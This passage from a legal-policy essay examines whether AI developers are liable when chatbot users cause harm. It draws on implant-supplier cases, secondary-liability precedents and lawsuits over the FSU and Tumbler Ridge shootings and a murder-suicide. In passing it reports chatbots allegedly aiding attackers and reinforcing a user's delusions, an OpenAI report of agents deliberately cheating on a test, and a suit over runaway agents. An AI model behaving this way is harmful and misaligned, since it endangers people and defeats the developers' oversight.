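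The closest evidence concerns lawsuits against device makers themselves. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted suits. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. They also found signs that litigation led companies to develop safer devices. The effect was much milder than for implants, perhaps because a device maker can redesign its own product, while DuPont could do little about Vitek's.

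Publicity can have a similar effect without liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital admitted that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers because the errors came mainly from the way hospitals had set up the machines. Even so, the makers added dose displays and alerts for excessive doses. Patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other diagnostic imaging technology between 2005–09 and 2010–15.

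### How far the implant lesson applies to AI

Galasso and Luo expect supplier liability to do the most damage when large suppliers serve many markets and can leave one without losing much, when many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and when the risks are hard to predict and to divide by contract. AI fits this description fairly well. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot could be bankrupted by lawsuits, as Vitek was, leaving injured patients to sue the developer of the underlying model. That developer could then ban medical uses, which would cut off careful start-ups as well as careless ones.

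A company that hosts its model is nevertheless in a much better position than DuPont was. It has a continuing relationship with its customers, can often see what they ask its model to do, and can cut off a dangerous one. It can also charge for the risk. Suppose 500 health-software companies each pay a developer $24,000 a year, for a total of $12 million, and the developer expects $3 million a year in claims. Raising its prices by a quarter would cover them. DuPont would have needed to multiply its price several thousand times. (The figures for the AI developer are invented, and one disastrous model error could far exceed them.)

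A developer that gives away its model's weights looks more like DuPont, since it earns nothing directly from a download and cannot see how people use the model. If liability drives AI suppliers out of risky markets, these developers are likely to be among the first to leave, perhaps by forbidding medical use in their licences.

The implant episode also gives little support to a general exemption for AI developers. DuPont's trouble was the cost and uncertainty of proving that it was not liable, so the part of the 1998 Act most worth copying is early dismissal for suppliers of sound, standard components. A court can fairly easily check at the start of a case whether a Teflon shipment met its specification, but it usually can't check as easily whether an AI model was defective. Pausing the exchange of evidence might therefore keep the developer's test results from the patient who most needed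 them.

Galasso and Luo recommend only targeted exemptions, because an exempt supplier has less reason to raise its prices or screen out unsafe customers. They cite the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who would make a supplier pay what an insolvent manufacturer cannot, provided the supplier can manage that risk efficiently. Under this rule, if a patient won $3 million from a chatbot company with only $500,000, the AI developer would owe the other $2.5 million. The rule is easier to defend when the developer reviews each medical customer before granting access than when it cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones.

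## Whether a user's misuse or crime relieves the developer

Just as a component supplier tries to pass responsibility to the company that finished the product, the developer in case E would try to pass it to the attacker who got a chatbot's help in giving a patient an overdose. In common morality, both can be at fault, as when a shopkeeper sells a knife to a customer who has said he plans to hurt someone with it. American courts often accept this too, but the outcome depends heavily on whether the victim accuses the developer of helping a criminal or of making a dangerous product.

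### Misuse, crimes and strangers

A maker need not design for every foolish use of its product, but it must allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning a use it did not intend but should have expected. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under someone's feet may be defective. The maker need not design the chair to prop up a car, because hardly anyone uses a chair that way. Any developer should expect some users to act like the nurse in case D, who enters a chatbot's dose without checking it.

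If the user committed a crime, the developer can argue that the crime was an intervening cause that broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Judges once accepted this argument fairly readily. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, however, a crime does not break that link if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot avoid liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar caused the loss.

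The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly about reckless driving in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made such driving foreseeable, and it rejected the station's free speech defence.

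In a negligence claim, the victim must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care. People ordinarily have no duty to control other adults or to warn strangers about them. A bus passenger who overhears a murder plot commits no tort by keeping quiet. But a defendant whose own conduct increased the danger, as the radio station's did, owes a duty. Someone who hands a car to a driver they know is drunk also owes one, under the doctrine of negligent entrustment.

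A special relationship with the dangerous person can also create a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

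A compiler maker fits none of these exceptions, since it normally knows nothing about its customers' plans and does nothing to improve them. An AI developer is harder to classify. It resembles the bus passenger if its only failing was not to call the police, but it is closer to the radio station if its chatbot made a plan more dangerous.

### Answering for a customer's wrong

Secondary liability makes one party answer for another's wrong. The US Supreme Court has considered it in five cases about suppliers of widely used goods and services.

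| Case | What the defendant supplied | Holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Sony v. Universal* (1984) | Betamax video recorders | Selling a copying machine does not make the seller liable for buyers' copyright infringement if the machine is capable of substantial lawful use |
| *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) | File-sharing software | A distributor that actively promotes infringement is liable for the infringement that results |
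| *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Social media accounts | Platforms did not aid and abet a terrorist attack by failing to remove the terrorist group's supporters |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | Guns sold through dealers | Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun companies aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales |
| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Internet access | A provider is liable for customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe |

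The lawful use in *Sony* was mostly recording television programmes to watch later. Grokster's software had lawful uses too, but the company had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for music piracy. It had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files. The justices counted this against the company but noted that the lack of a filter would not prove unlawful intent by itself. An AI developer could cite that remark if a victim argued that weak safeguards showed a wish to help criminals.

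On March 25, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability further in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices about infringing subscribers, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. As Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Justice Thomas's opinion allows the necessary intent to be proved only by showing that a provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the majority seemingly rejected an older test that made a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

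Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left more room for aiding-and-abetting claims. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, complain that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they think the decision is good on balance.

These rulings would strongly protect a compiler maker whose customer wrote a virus. They also help the developer of a general chatbot against a claim that it aided a crime, because the chatbot has an enormous number of lawful uses. But three of the five rulings are about copyright, and judges need not apply them to a shooting. *Taamneh* is closer to such a case, because the justices drew on ordinary tort law when they required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. They emphasised that the platforms' recommendation systems treated terrorist videos like any other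 content. A chatbot writes a new answer to each request, which makes its developer's role harder to describe as passive. Still, it would be difficult to prove that anyone at the company knowingly took part, because an employee rarely sees the answer before the attacker does.

*Smith & Wesson* also depended on the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, a federal law that bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, arguing that the makers had kept supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, held that Mexico's allegations did not show the makers had joined in the dealers' crimes.

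The Act has another exception, for injuries caused by a defective design. But if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury. Congress would have had little reason to write this rule if a user's crime always relieved the maker under ordinary law. AI developers have no comparable federal statute.

### Snapchat's speed filter

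A defect claim concerns the maker's own work, so the victim need not show that the maker wanted anyone to do wrong. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is a clear example. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Two young men and a teenage driver died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Parents of two of them alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour, and that the company knew this.

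A federal trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the parents were suing Snap over its own design, and that Snap could have made a safer app without changing what its users published. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) concerned an injured stranger, whereas everyone killed in *Lemmon* was in the car with the app's user. Another driver, allegedly using the filter at more than 100 miles per hour, hit Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia. The Supreme Court of Georgia held that a maker's duty to design a reasonably safe product can cover foreseeable injuries to third parties, even when a user deliberately misuses the product. It left causation to a lower court.

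*Maynard* is the better precedent for someone harmed by a chatbot's user, but its reach is limited because the speed filter tempted drivers to speed and had little practical value. Snap could remove it with almost no loss to anyone. A chatbot's ability to explain chemistry or firearms is useful to many people, and its developer can claim that the answers are protected speech.

### The Florida State University shooting

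In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University the year before. Prosecutors say ChatGPT gave the gunman practical advice about the attack (Martin 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). Joshi argues that OpenAI could foresee such an attack and put profit ahead of preventing it. In August a survivor filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

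OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" using information widely available to the public, and had not encouraged anything illegal. This defence treats ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that gave ordinary information to a gunman who chose to use it for harm. It is strongest on causation, because the chatbot may have made no difference if he could have found the same facts in a few minutes with a search engine. It is weaker if the chatbot selected and combined those facts to suit a plan he had described, because that can save an attacker work and correct his mistakes.

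Besides pleading ignorance, OpenAI argued in its September motion to dismiss that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reports. Both arguments address the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone about this user. They are weaker against a design claim, for which Joshi would need to show only that OpenAI should have expected some users to plan violence. She has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motion appears to be pending.

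In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a killer followed its instructions. Instructions for a crime can therefore lose constitutional protection. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

### Two suits over one murder-suicide

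In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut house they shared, and then killed himself. That December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued it in federal court. Both estates allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his mother was conspiring against him. Their shared claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

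The idea of an intervening cause is unusually hard to apply in these suits. A crime most convincingly breaks the chain of causation when the criminal chose it freely, and the estates say the product helped destroy Soelberg's grip on reality. OpenAI can answer that he was already ill and that most people who talk to a chatbot about their fears harm nobody. The estates would then need evidence that the conversations made him more dangerous and did not merely record his decline.

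Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the Lyons case for the overlapping state one, partly because the two deaths raise different questions. A developer might know that its chatbot could drive a delusional user to suicide without knowing that it could lead him to kill someone else, so Seeborg thought a finding about one risk might not decide the other. That distinction could hurt Adams's estate, although she had even less chance than her son to protect herself. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable to either of them.

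### The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge

The most detailed evidence of what a developer knew comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. She had opened a second account.

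McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits in federal court in California. Thirty of them may be the suits that witnesses announced in September. British Columbia's premier blamed those suits on OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general complained that the company would not hand over the shooter's conversations.

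The plaintiffs allege negligence, saying that two employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says it concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for alerting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town for not doing so.

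Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, argues that OpenAI had a duty like the therapist's in *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good defence to a claim under California's statute on therapists, but an incomplete one because courts can recognise other special relationships. A more serious difficulty for Stacey is that the statute requires a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar never named a person or place, even a licensed therapist might have had no duty to warn anyone.

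OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This argument may help against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but it has little bearing on the claim that employees should have called the police, because a court could impose that duty without restricting what ChatGPT says.

OpenAI also wants the cases moved. In September it said British Columbia's courts were best placed to decide questions about local policing, schools and mental health treatment, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

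In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations secret and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from material about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue". The responses matter because if ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, it would have added to the danger. Otherwise, the plaintiffs must rely mainly on OpenAI's silence and show a special relationship or some other basis for a duty to speak.

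### An insurer's legal bills

The plaintiff in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer, had also not used the chatbot, but nobody was physically hurt. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to Nippon Life, she then consulted ChatGPT, dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process.

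OpenAI told the federal court in Chicago that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, and so cannot have the knowledge that a claim of interference requires. It also argued that the insurer, Nippon Life, should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The insurer answered that product liability makes OpenAI responsible for its tool, and that the company showed its own intent in how it trained the model. Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) reports that the insurer also cited OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI describes its agents as pursuing a goal and deliberately cheating on a test.

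OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in the shooting cases because interfering with a contract is an intentional wrong. Showing that a model pursues goals does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement. The insurer does allege that OpenAI knew of her chats through its monitoring, which would help its case more if true. The insurer's appeal to product liability seems misplaced, since it has not pleaded a product claim and its losses are purely financial.

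Kalish thinks the insurer may have chosen the wrong law for its separate licensing claim. The insurer sued under an Illinois statute originally aimed at unlicensed individuals, not under a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. The court had not decided OpenAI's motion to dismiss by 9 October.

### Florida and eight other states

State governments have used laws that partly avoid the problem of the user's crime. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It contrasts advertisements presenting ChatGPT as reliable and safe for families with allegations that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data. The state is asking the court to stop these practices and hold Altman personally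 liable. In September, its attorney general requested an emergency order to halt OpenAI's model development (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own consumer-protection suits on 14 October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to hurt others. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it already had protections for children, including safeguards against violent and sexual content, and that it wanted industry-wide rules. California's November suit over runaway agents took a similar approach.

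A state alleging deception can focus on what the company told the public about its product, and need not prove that a particular shooter would have failed without ChatGPT. The nuisance claims are more doubtful. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them. A developer that hosts its chatbot keeps control of it, so that reason would not help OpenAI much. But the court also objected to using nuisance law against lawful products in general, and other judges may agree.

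### A reply to a stated plan

Three kinds of evidence could distinguish these cases from one about a compiler. The first is evidence that the tool tailored its answer to an intention the user had declared. A compiler translates a virus and a payroll program by the same rules, and the source code seldom shows what its author intends to do. If the attacker in case E told a chatbot that he wanted to kill a patient and it adjusted its advice to that goal, the developer could hardly claim to have given him the same service as everyone else.

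Under *Cox*, a court would still ask whether the developer had tailored the whole service to crime, and the developer of a general chatbot has not done that. The evidence is therefore more useful in a design claim, where the patient's family could argue that a reasonable model would have refused.

A model can refuse a request based on what the user openly states without any employee reading the conversation, so the refusal intrudes little on privacy. Some novelists and researchers would lose useful answers. Attackers would learn to hide their purpose or call it fiction, so the safeguard would not prevent every attack. A court could reasonably expect a model to refuse a declared plan without expecting it to guess the purpose of every ordinary question.

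### Warnings in the company's records

Evidence that a developer's employees knew about a particular user is stronger than proof that some user was bound to be dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge allegations involve such knowledge, which a compiler maker would almost never have. Knowledge alone does not prove aiding and abetting, as *Taamneh* and *Cox* show, but it makes the harm foreseeable and may persuade a judge to recognise a duty.

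How much privacy users lose depends on how early the duty to report begins. As an invented example, suppose reviewers at a large company judge 2,000 users a year to be credible threats, and 20 of them would otherwise attack someone. Reporting all 2,000 would send the police to 1,980 people who would have hurt nobody, some of them ill or in countries with brutal police. Other users might stop confiding thoughts that a chatbot could have helped them with. Requiring a report only when trained staff find a serious and fairly specific threat would spare many of these people but would miss some attackers.

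Companies already face complaints over reading users' chats. In a proposed class action, two users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy while outside contractors read millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A duty that applied only to companies with records of a threat would give companies another reason not to keep such records. Courts could weaken that incentive by asking what a reasonable host would have noticed, but this would push companies towards more monitoring.

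### Safeguards that already existed

It is harder for a developer to call a precaution impractical if it had already built it. Lyons alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its own safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had a way of banning dangerous users and a procedure for referring them to the police. The plaintiffs can argue from this that doing more would have been easy.

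Some safeguards are easier to apply than others. Turning on a tested filter may add almost no burden beyond some wrong refusals. Keeping a banned user from returning may require identity documents or tracking across devices, which would end anonymous use for millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A court should therefore weigh the burden of the missing safeguard, and should not treat a developer's decision to ban a user as proof that it could easily have kept that user out.

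Liability for imperfect safeguards could also discourage companies from building them. A rule of evidence in American federal courts partly addresses this: plaintiffs generally cannot use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule would not cover a safeguard the company had before the injury and failed to use.

### A decision on duty

The most useful ruling would be one from the Supreme Court of California on whether a developer owes a duty to strangers when its chatbot has helped a user plan violence or its staff have identified the user as a threat. That court held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant who did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it unless a special relationship exists. The court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as creating danger, and whether a company that reviews users' conversations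 has a special relationship with those users.

The Tumbler Ridge cases are well suited to this because they contain allegations of both kinds. If Judge Corley keeps the cases and applies California law, the question could reach the California Supreme Court through the Ninth Circuit. If she sends them to British Columbia, Canadian judges will decide it under Canadian negligence law. Suzanne Adams's estate could still bring an appeal in California on the chatbot's design, but not on whether OpenAI should have called the police.
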